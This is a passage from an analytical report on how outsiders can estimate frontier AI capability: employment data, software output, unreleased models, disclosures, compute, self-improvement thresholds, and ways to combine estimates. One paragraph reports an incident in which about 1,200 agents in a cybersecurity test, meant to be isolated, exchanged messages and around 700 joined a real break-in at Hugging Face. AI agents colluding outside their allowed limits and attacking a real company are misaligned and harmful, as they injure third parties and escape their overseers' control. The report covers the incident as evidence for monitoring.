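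Heavy use of AI can be just as misleading, because it may bring only a small gain in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new functions in US code written in the programming language Python. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

### Better models or more practice

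He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing skill with the tools. New Claude models came out while developers were using AI more every month, and when the researchers pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off under the models Opus 4 and 4.1 and rose sharply after Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models drove the later gains, and is some of the best evidence linking output to capability. It isn't conclusive, because the developers may also have improved with practice, and there is probably much more to learn about directing an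 agent than about accepting autocomplete suggestions.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI takes over simple office work, employers might first stop hiring people to do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for this in records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could speed up each task.

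Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 81% (0.89 / 1.10) of what it would have been if it had kept pace. This is the headline 19% shortfall, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than departures and was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks.

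Each of the main rival explanations predicts that the gap will shrink once the analyst allows for it. These figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for the same age group:

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
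| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

*Interest rates and technology firms.* Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Neither seems to explain much of the gap, which also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

Managers may find it harder to train beginners who work from home. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found a link with AI. The two teams probably disagree because they used different data.

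Education is the most serious rival explanation. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, but jobs more exposed to AI did only slightly worse than less exposed ones. This counts against the claim that AI is shutting recent graduates out of work, because exposure should matter among graduates' jobs too. But exposed jobs also did worse in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a problem specific to graduates wouldn't explain. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

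Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic in 2020 and then lost ground. Of the 30-point fall since the peak, about 13 points reversed that boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below where they were before it.

The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the employment gap for young workers. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large national survey, and the interval around the survey estimate includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the authors' own summary, reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

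Timing is another problem. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and the models available then were far weaker than today's, so AI's capabilities can't explain much of the early effects. The continued growth of the effects since then fits an AI explanation better.

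AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, that wouldn't mean it can do 19% of a young worker's job. One manager may stop hiring because she expects AI to improve, while another may keep hiring because somebody has to check its work. The exposure ratings don't help either, because they describe what is technically feasible and not what workers have gained, as Murugan and colleagues point out.

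### Large effects and small effects

A large effect on employment or output that nothing else explains is strong evidence that an AI system is capable, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it isn't, because delays and bottlenecks can keep the effect of even a very capable system small.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do most of a certain job. If it can't, there is still a 5% chance that she will see a large change in that job's sector for an unrelated reason. If it can, the chance is 20% after one year and 80% after ten.

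| Time on sale | Probability that it can do the job, if she sees a large effect | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 80% | 46% |
| Ten years | 94% | 17% |

Seeing no economic effect after one year barely changes an observer's estimate of an AI system's capability, though after ten years it is strong evidence that the system is not highly capable. But no frontier model stays in use for close to ten years. The lack of a large effect on national productivity since 2022 mostly reflects the models of 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of what a model released last month can do.

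The software evidence covers both developers' activity and the use of new apps, and it shows that small final effects can hide large abilities. Commits by AI adopters nearly tripled, but anyone who looked only at the use of new apps would have seen no effect of AI.

A large effect is strong evidence only once somebody has tried hard to explain it in other ways. The company's output doubled, but He and colleagues put the gain at 46% after allowing for other changes, and adjusting for education halves the gap for young workers. The 5% in the example would be much too low for an unadjusted figure.

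### Missing abilities or slow adoption

Some sceptics think it is too generous to AI to blame its lack of impact on slow adoption. They see slow adoption as a symptom of missing abilities, such as learning on the job or noticing one's own mistakes. A company can hire a new employee and get useful work from her within weeks, without redesigning its processes. If a system could really do the same job, they argue, it could start in much the same way, and companies would rush to use it.

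This is a good argument against the claim that today's systems can replace a whole remote worker, but it is much weaker against narrower claims. A system that writes excellent code but can't judge what customers want is very capable at one thing, and a company would have to reorganize to benefit from it. Some obstacles, such as private data, also have little to do with ability.

To judge how much slow adoption could explain, an analyst has to know how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms about this in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and later widened the question to any business function. The new wording also counts a factory that uses AI only to write advertisements, so the reported share can jump even if no firm changes what it does. Figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same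 wording. The share also doesn't reflect how much each firm uses AI, so a firm with one enthusiastic user counts the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI.

Better data could separate the two explanations, because they predict different things:

| Observation | If slow adoption is the limit | If missing ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have used AI heavily for years | They keep pulling ahead of others | Their gains level off |
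| New firms without old processes | They need far fewer people for the same output | They need about as many as older firms |
| A better model arrives and nothing else changes | Output hardly moves | Output rises quickly |
| Abandoned AI projects | Managers blame approvals, training or access to data | Managers blame errors and rework |

No single row is decisive, since a firm can face both limits at once. The rise in commits after Opus 4.5 looks more like the right-hand column, because it suggests that the earlier models' abilities had been limiting those developers.

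At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The company's budget and rules were the same for both, so slow adoption by the company can't easily explain the difference. Current tools may be worse at large, old programs. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and developers may have used AI less on the old code. Records of how often developers tried AI on the old code and discarded the result would help settle the question.

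## Detecting capability that has not been released

Employment and software output reflect systems that people can buy, usually ones that have been on sale for a while. A company's best model may be available only to its staff. Outsiders can often learn that such a model exists from an announcement, a leak or a published result, but it is much harder to find out how capable the model is and how much of the company's research it does.

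### Why releases lag

Staff can start using a new model as soon as it helps them, while customers must wait for tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards for a model with that ability.

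Business reasons can add to the delay. A company short of chips may be able to run its largest model for a few thousand employees but not for millions of customers. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model the company sells.

These are the known gaps for four recent models:

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | Release | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested an early version | April 2026, to selected organisations | About a month |
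| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, when OpenAI warned about its hacking ability | 3 September 2026, to selected customers | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had shelved it | None | Not released |
| Model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on fluid equations | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 55 days |

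OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to gain more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead.

Each gap is a minimum, because it starts when outsiders first tested or heard of the model, and staff may have used it long before then. The table also leaves out any model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

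An unreleased model three months ahead of the public frontier may not be much more capable than the best public model. The best score on the Epoch index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so three months of progress would add about 3.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of most scores. But this assumes that progress inside the company is no faster than progress outside. If it were twice as fast, the unreleased model would be about 7 points ahead.

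Some models might never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

### What insiders disclose

More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills about these debates, and some said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Neither company disputed this in the replies she quotes, so it is probably true. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people who think a model is too dangerous to release have a reason to stress its power, and so do people selling it. At a cloud-computing conference on 1 December, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving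 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

OpenAI has also published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have finished their initial training but not the later stages. The figures appeared on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training.

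If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−log-perplexity) gives a typical probability for the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to show new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

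Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's full perplexity chart shows a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. This is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts code better than anything it sells.

Log-perplexity doesn't show how much more the unreleased model can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities, although they are 26 points apart on the Epoch index, because the measure doesn't capture reasoning and other later training. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges this limit. He adds that nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so small gains near it may matter more than they appear to.

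OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the older and newer values may not be comparable, a concern Mowshowitz notes. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its test sample is small. For now, the figures are most useful for comparing OpenAI's recent models with one another, especially as other companies have published nothing similar.

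### Hiring, data and power

Without such disclosures, an outsider has to look for side effects. If AI were doing much of the research, a company might hire fewer researchers while it kept hiring salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
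|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Rapid sales growth explains this pattern just as well. Suppose a company advertises 20 research jobs and 80 others, and a year later 20 research jobs and 230 others. Research has fallen from 20% to 8% of the company's openings, although the company wants as many new researchers as before.

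The counts are also small. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings and only about 50 research openings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing can lead to ten hires or none. It is also unclear whether more capable AI would reduce research hiring or increase it, because a researcher who can direct a hundred AI agents may be worth hiring at almost any salary.

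Purchases of training data are similarly hard to interpret. AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade answers. If models could write and grade their own problems, these purchases should fall, starting with the easier material. But they could also fall because a company changed suppliers, ran short of money, moved the work in-house or found that expert-written data didn't help much. They could even rise if faster research revealed more uses for good data. Outsiders can hardly measure any of this, since there are few estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Accounts from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI would cover only part of that spending.

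Data centres are easier to observe. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and permits and utility records often give a site's power. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. An analyst can turn this into a limit on training compute by assuming, for example, that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

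- chips = 946,000 kW / 2 kW = 473,000
- operations in 90 days = 473,000 · 10¹⁵ · 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The result is a rough upper limit on the compute that a single training run at the site could use in that time, since the owner may use the chips for something else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training.

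If AI were doing much of the research, more of a company's chips would be running AI researchers. From above, the data centre would look the same. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI on internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. No satellite could have detected that. (The figure also sounds larger than it is. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one can't have been above 1% at the start.)

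### Releases and published results

Faster research should eventually lead to faster releases. OpenAI dates the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. With the two Astra releases and GPT-6.2 Sol, that makes seven models in under eleven weeks.

Most new model releases are probably not separate advances. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's token prices, so it may be a cheaper version of something the company already had. A company can also split one improvement into several releases to stay in the news. A slow pace of releases is no more informative than a fast one, because safety delays can hold back the strongest models. An analyst should therefore look at how much the best score rises over a year and ignore the number of product names.

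Published results are much better evidence, because each one gives a lower bound on what some model can do. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't say which version of Claude he used, but Mills calls it an unreleased research version. His timeline, as described in International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, runs from October to 16 November. If Mills is right, that version was in use inside Anthropic by then.

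Alpöge released the proof as files for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis. Exame reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library have since said they verified the proof.

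Even a correct proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Alpöge chose the approach, adapting a 1969 proof of a related result, and credits Claude with crucial steps near the end. Companies also announce successes and say little about failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. Solving 300 problems out of 400 is very different evidence of capability from solving 300 out of 40,000.

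Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI research. A computer can check a proof, but judging a new training method can take weeks of experiments on thousands of chips. Companies have good reason to publish a proof and to keep a better training method secret, so the lack of published breakthroughs in AI research is almost no evidence that AI isn't making them.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Its R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with people supervising, at a level Anthropic calls AL4. That estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

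These figures show that Anthropic's staff delegate far more work to AI than they used to, but not that research has become faster. If writing code takes 30% of researchers' time and AI does 80% of it instantly, research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3, according to the earlier bottleneck formula. If checking the AI's code takes as long as writing it did, research does not speed up.

The shares can also rise because AI adds work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people lead 100 projects and Claude starts 35 minor ones of its own, Claude leads 26% of all projects, even though the original 100 proceed as before. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so a change in how generously Claude rates its own work would change the index.

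According to Mogensen and Stockton, Ajeya Cotra would rather know what fraction of code changes AI mostly writes and mostly reviews. This seems a better measure, since it drops wherever a person still has to check the work. She also wants to know how much higher-level decision-making companies give their AI systems. Anthropic has published something close to this. When it compared research decisions by Claude with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

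According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. This explanation is fairly modest, since a company that wanted to impress investors could easily have claimed more.

### When progress would feed itself

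Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which numbers would settle the question. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that finds better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In the basic version this requires

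*r* · *u* · *c* > 1

where

- *r* is the return to research, calculated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index
- *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, so *r* is 1. Data on models' scores and training compute put *c* at about 6.5. The condition holds if *u* is above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each index point would have to add more than about 15% to research effort.

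To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

That is below 15%, and even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research, which also needs chips for experiments. (The survey also appeared with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points may not match the models the staff were rating.) But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

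The threshold itself is uncertain. Other estimates in the paper put the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold, and research effort may now be growing faster because companies run so many AI agents. With *c* still at 6.5, the threshold becomes:

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows by 3× | Research effort grows by 6× |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 25% |
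| 10× | 7% | 12% |

In the lower left cell, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that no such acceleration has started yet therefore depends on growth rates that outsiders can only guess.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like companies to publish:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company
- how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers
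- how many technical advances AI produced.

They found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. All three could be published without revealing how a model works, though companies might still worry about what rivals could learn from them.

The paper also explains why an acceleration might not show up in products. AI could become much better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms without getting much better at law, medicine or office work. Revenue and output would then rise slowly while research inside the company sped up. But a few months of very fast progress wouldn't show that it will last, because AI may quickly improve one part of training and then stall when another part becomes the bottleneck.

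### Dating capability from open-weight models

Analysts can use open-weight models to estimate when companies first had an ability. They record when a closed model first reached a given benchmark score and when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the recent lag is roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers of open-weight models probably tune them more closely to public tests, so the lag on private questions is the better guide.

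Suppose the first open-weight model to complete some task is released in December 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months, closed models on sale could probably first do the task between February and April 2026. If their developers tested them for a month before release, a company probably first had a model with this ability between January and March. This estimate is useful when nobody tested closed models on the task at the time.

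The method only works for abilities that open-weight models have already matched, so it leaves out every gap that has not yet closed, including the largest ones. It would therefore not detect an increase in the lead of unreleased models until open-weight models caught up.

The lag between open-weight models and closed ones may not hold for models that companies never release. Some developers of open-weight models train on the answers of closed ones, which they can't do with a model they have no access to. If companies kept their best models private, open-weight models might get closer to released products while falling further behind the true frontier, and anyone who tracked only the public figures would think that open-weight models were catching up.

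### Laws, evaluators and incidents

Some laws now cover internal use of AI models, but the public sees little of the information developers must report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report on a specific model only when it deploys that model to others.

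New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but most of the Act's duties apply only to models the company puts on the market. Neither law requires a company to tell the public how capable its best internal model is.

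Mogensen and Stockton write that Cotra doubts confidential reports to a government are enough. She thinks a small agency with few technical staff would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly, and that outside researchers need to debate it publicly. She proposes instead that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they release a model. This would remove most of the guesswork about the gap between internal and released models, as long as companies tested their best models properly.

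Embedded evaluators are independent testers who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. They can see models and records that nobody outside can, but what they can publish depends on the company. METR's report on Anthropic is available only with parts removed. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who suspects that the full version includes Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he has no inside information. Even a censored report can be useful if the evaluators state their overall conclusion and what kinds of evidence they had to leave out.

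Incident reports have so far revealed the most about what unreleased models can do. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders learned from this that the models could break into a real company and coordinate on a large scale, which no published benchmark had shown. But incident reports reveal an ability only if it causes trouble and somebody notices, so they would miss a model that did excellent research without causing any trouble.

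## Combining the signals into one estimate

An analyst who uses several of these methods will usually get conflicting answers. A recall test may put a model at 5 trillion parameters while its price suggests 2 trillion, or benchmark scores may rise sharply while employment barely changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect signals instead of relying on one, but give no formula for doing so. The procedure below uses arithmetic from meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

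1. Name the target. "The total parameters of GPT-5.5" is a target, but "how advanced GPT-5.5 is" isn't.
2. Discard signals that don't bear on it.
3. Put the remaining signals on one scale. For sizes this is a logarithmic scale, because the errors are factors, such as "within a factor of two".
4. Give the more precise signals more weight.
5. Ask which errors could have a common cause, and widen the range accordingly.
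6. Report the range, and say which new facts would change it.

It isn't always obvious which signals to discard. Anyone estimating a model's size from its price needs to know whether it is sold far below cost, but Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 is almost no evidence about the cost of serving Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times revenue. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). The operating loss was only $693 million.

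### A size estimate in logarithms

Li suggests narrowing the range from his recall test by combining the test's result with estimates based on price and speed. For GPT-5.5, his test gives 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Suppose a price-based estimate gives 2 trillion, with a 90% interval of a factor of 2 in each direction. This second estimate is invented, so combining the two doesn't give a real estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

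| | Recall test | Price (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 4.7 trillion | 2 trillion |
| log₁₀ of the estimate, in trillions | 0.672 | 0.301 |
| 90% factor | 3.2 | 2 |
| log₁₀ of the factor, *h* | 0.505 | 0.301 |
| 1 / *h*² | 3.9 | 11.0 |
| Weight | 26% | 74% |

Each weight is the signal's 1 / *h*² divided by the total. The combined estimate is

0.26 · 0.672 + 0.74 · 0.301 = 0.398

which is the logarithm of 2.5 trillion. If the errors are independent, the new *h* is 1 / √(3.9 + 11.0) = 0.259, a factor of 1.8. The 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.5 trillion.

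Before averaging the two estimates, the analyst should check that they are compatible. Independent errors of this size would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten, so the gap does not suggest a problem.

The recall test's factor of 3.2 is probably too small because it leaves out the choice of scoring rule. If that choice adds an independent error with a 90% factor of 2, the total *h* is √(0.505² + 0.301²) = 0.588, a factor of 3.9. The combined estimate hardly changes, becoming 2.4 trillion with a factor of 1.9, because the price already had most of the weight.

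An error in the price-based estimate would do more damage. Suppose the analyst assumes that OpenAI keeps half of its revenue after serving costs. If OpenAI actually keeps 85%, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, serving each token costs only 30% of what the analyst assumed, and the price-based estimate falls to 600 billion. The weighted average would then be about 1 trillion. But the two estimates would differ by a factor of nearly 8, and independent errors of the stated size would produce such a gap only about once in 80 cases. The analyst should conclude that at least one interval is too narrow and look for the mistake instead of reporting the average. The list of facts that would change the estimate should therefore begin with a reliable figure for OpenAI's margin.

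A lower bound raises the bottom of the range if it is above the current bottom, but it doesn't belong in the average. Nikolić's method can't return a bound above 405 billion parameters, so it wouldn't change this range.

### Errors with a common cause

The recall and price estimates could both be too high for the same reason. If OpenAI has unusually good training data, GPT-5.5 may recall more facts than an open-weight model of its size, and OpenAI may also be able to charge more for it. With a correlation *ρ* between the two errors and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the combined half-width is given by

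*h*² = *w*₁² · *h*₁² + *w*₂² · *h*₂² + 2 · *ρ* · *w*₁ · *w*₂ · *h*₁ · *h*₂

Keeping the original weights, the estimate stays at 2.5 trillion and the range widens:

| Correlation | 90% factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 4.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 5.1 trillion |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 to 5.7 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate is no more precise than the price alone.

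The analyst could also choose new weights that minimise the error for a given correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the recall test's weight falls to 8% and the estimate to 2.1 trillion. At 0.8, the weight turns negative and the estimate is 1.5 trillion, below both inputs. The formula is right if the correlation is 0.8, but nobody has measured it, so it seems safer to keep the simple weights and widen the range.

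Shared errors also limit what an analyst gains by collecting more signals. If *n* signals are equally precise and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent signals. Ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Two recall tests, such as Li's and Nikolić's, probably have a higher correlation than that, since a company that trains longer on the same texts would look too large on both.

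Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals of when artificial general intelligence might arrive. They call trends in computing power and capital investment highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws moderately so, and forecasts of economic impact weak. The ratings are supposed to reflect how consistent and independent each signal is. But they also warn that the companies investing the most make the boldest forecasts, so investment and company forecasts don't confirm each other. The high rating for capital investment therefore seems generous, and an analyst should treat a company's forecasts and its spending as roughly one signal.

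### Past estimates and later figures

The best way to find out whether stated errors are honest is to compare old estimates with figures that companies disclose. There are few such cases:

| Outside estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, from token probabilities | Same, confirmed privately | None |
| Grok 4, from Li's recall test: 2.0 trillion parameters | 3 trillion | 1.5 times too low |
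| Grok 4, figure published at launch: 1.7 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.8 times too low |
| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from press reports: $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion | 1% too low |
| OpenAI's recurring revenue in September 2026, from unnamed sources: nearly $70 billion | About $50 billion | 40% too high |

The 3 trillion parameter figure for Grok 4 comes from Elon Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as either Grok 3 or Grok 4. He was promoting a model that xAI hadn't released, and no outsider has checked the numbers. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives the lower figure of 1.7 trillion without giving a source.

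If Musk is right, the recall test did fairly well. It estimated 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, correctly placing them at about the same size, and both 90% intervals include 3 trillion. But this was an easy check to pass. Each interval spans a factor of ten, and the faulty first version of the method, which put Grok 4 at roughly 3 to 4 trillion, would also have passed, as would a simple guess of 2 trillion. Musk had also given his figures before Li published anything, so this wasn't a blind prediction.

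The test may have failed on a later model, Grok 4.20. Its estimate for that model is 689 billion parameters, with an interval that ends at 2.2 trillion. If xAI built Grok 4.20 on the same network as Grok 4, the true size lies outside the interval. It's unclear from Musk's statement whether xAI did.

The record for revenue is better when the figure covers a completed period. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) cited the $16.8 billion before Anthropic had reported the quarter, and the figure in the amended filing was within about 1% of it. The $47 billion run rate reported for late May also fits the filing, since second-quarter revenue works out to about $46 billion a year.

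These cases aren't a fair sample, because outsiders can check an estimate only when a company chooses to disclose the answer or is legally required to. Size estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent flagship models remain unchecked. The Grok cases don't justify narrowing the recall test's interval, and a single company is too little evidence to correct for the tendency to underestimate.

### A capability judgement from conflicting signals

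Averaging doesn't work for a question such as whether a released system can do most of the tasks in ordinary office jobs. Suppose that the system has excellent benchmark scores and its maker's revenue is rising fast, but overall employment in office jobs has stayed flat. At least three explanations are possible:

- *Broad ability*: the system can do most of these tasks, and employers are slow to adopt it.
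- *Narrow ability*: it is excellent at programming and unreliable at most other work.
- *Test training*: its maker prepared it for the benchmarks, and it is much less useful than they suggest.

For each explanation, the analyst writes down how likely each signal would be if that explanation were true. All the percentages here are assumptions, and a reader who disagrees can replace them.

| | Broad ability | Narrow ability | Test training |
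|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Flat employment | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Rising revenue | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Product of the three | 0.378 | 0.270 | 0.043 |
| Probability, if all three start out equally likely | 55% | 39% | 6% |

Dividing one entry in a row by another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly that signal favours one explanation over the other. High scores favour broad over narrow ability by 90 / 60, or 1.5 to 1, but they don't distinguish broad ability from test training. Revenue favours broad ability over test training by 12 to 1, because it is much harder to fake than a score.

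Flat employment favours narrow over broad ability by only 1.3 to 1. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that the lack of visible economy-wide effects fits several explanations, including slow adoption.

Multiplying the rows assumes that the signals are independent under each explanation, which is doubtful for narrow ability. Many benchmarks test programming, and much of AI companies' revenue comes from programming tools, so a narrow system that programs well enough to get high scores will probably sell well too. Raising the chance of rising revenue in the narrow-ability column from 50% to 80% changes the result to 44% for broad ability, 51% for narrow ability and 5% for test training. The signals rule out test training fairly well, but they don't show whether the ability is broad.

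More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help much, since another high score in programming is about as likely under either explanation. A better test would be to give the system complete office tasks that don't involve programming and have people grade the results blind. Suppose the chance of doing well is 70% with broad ability, 10% with narrow ability and 5% with test training. A good result would raise the probability of broad ability from 44% to about 85%, and a bad one would lower it to about 21%.

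### Signals a company can distort

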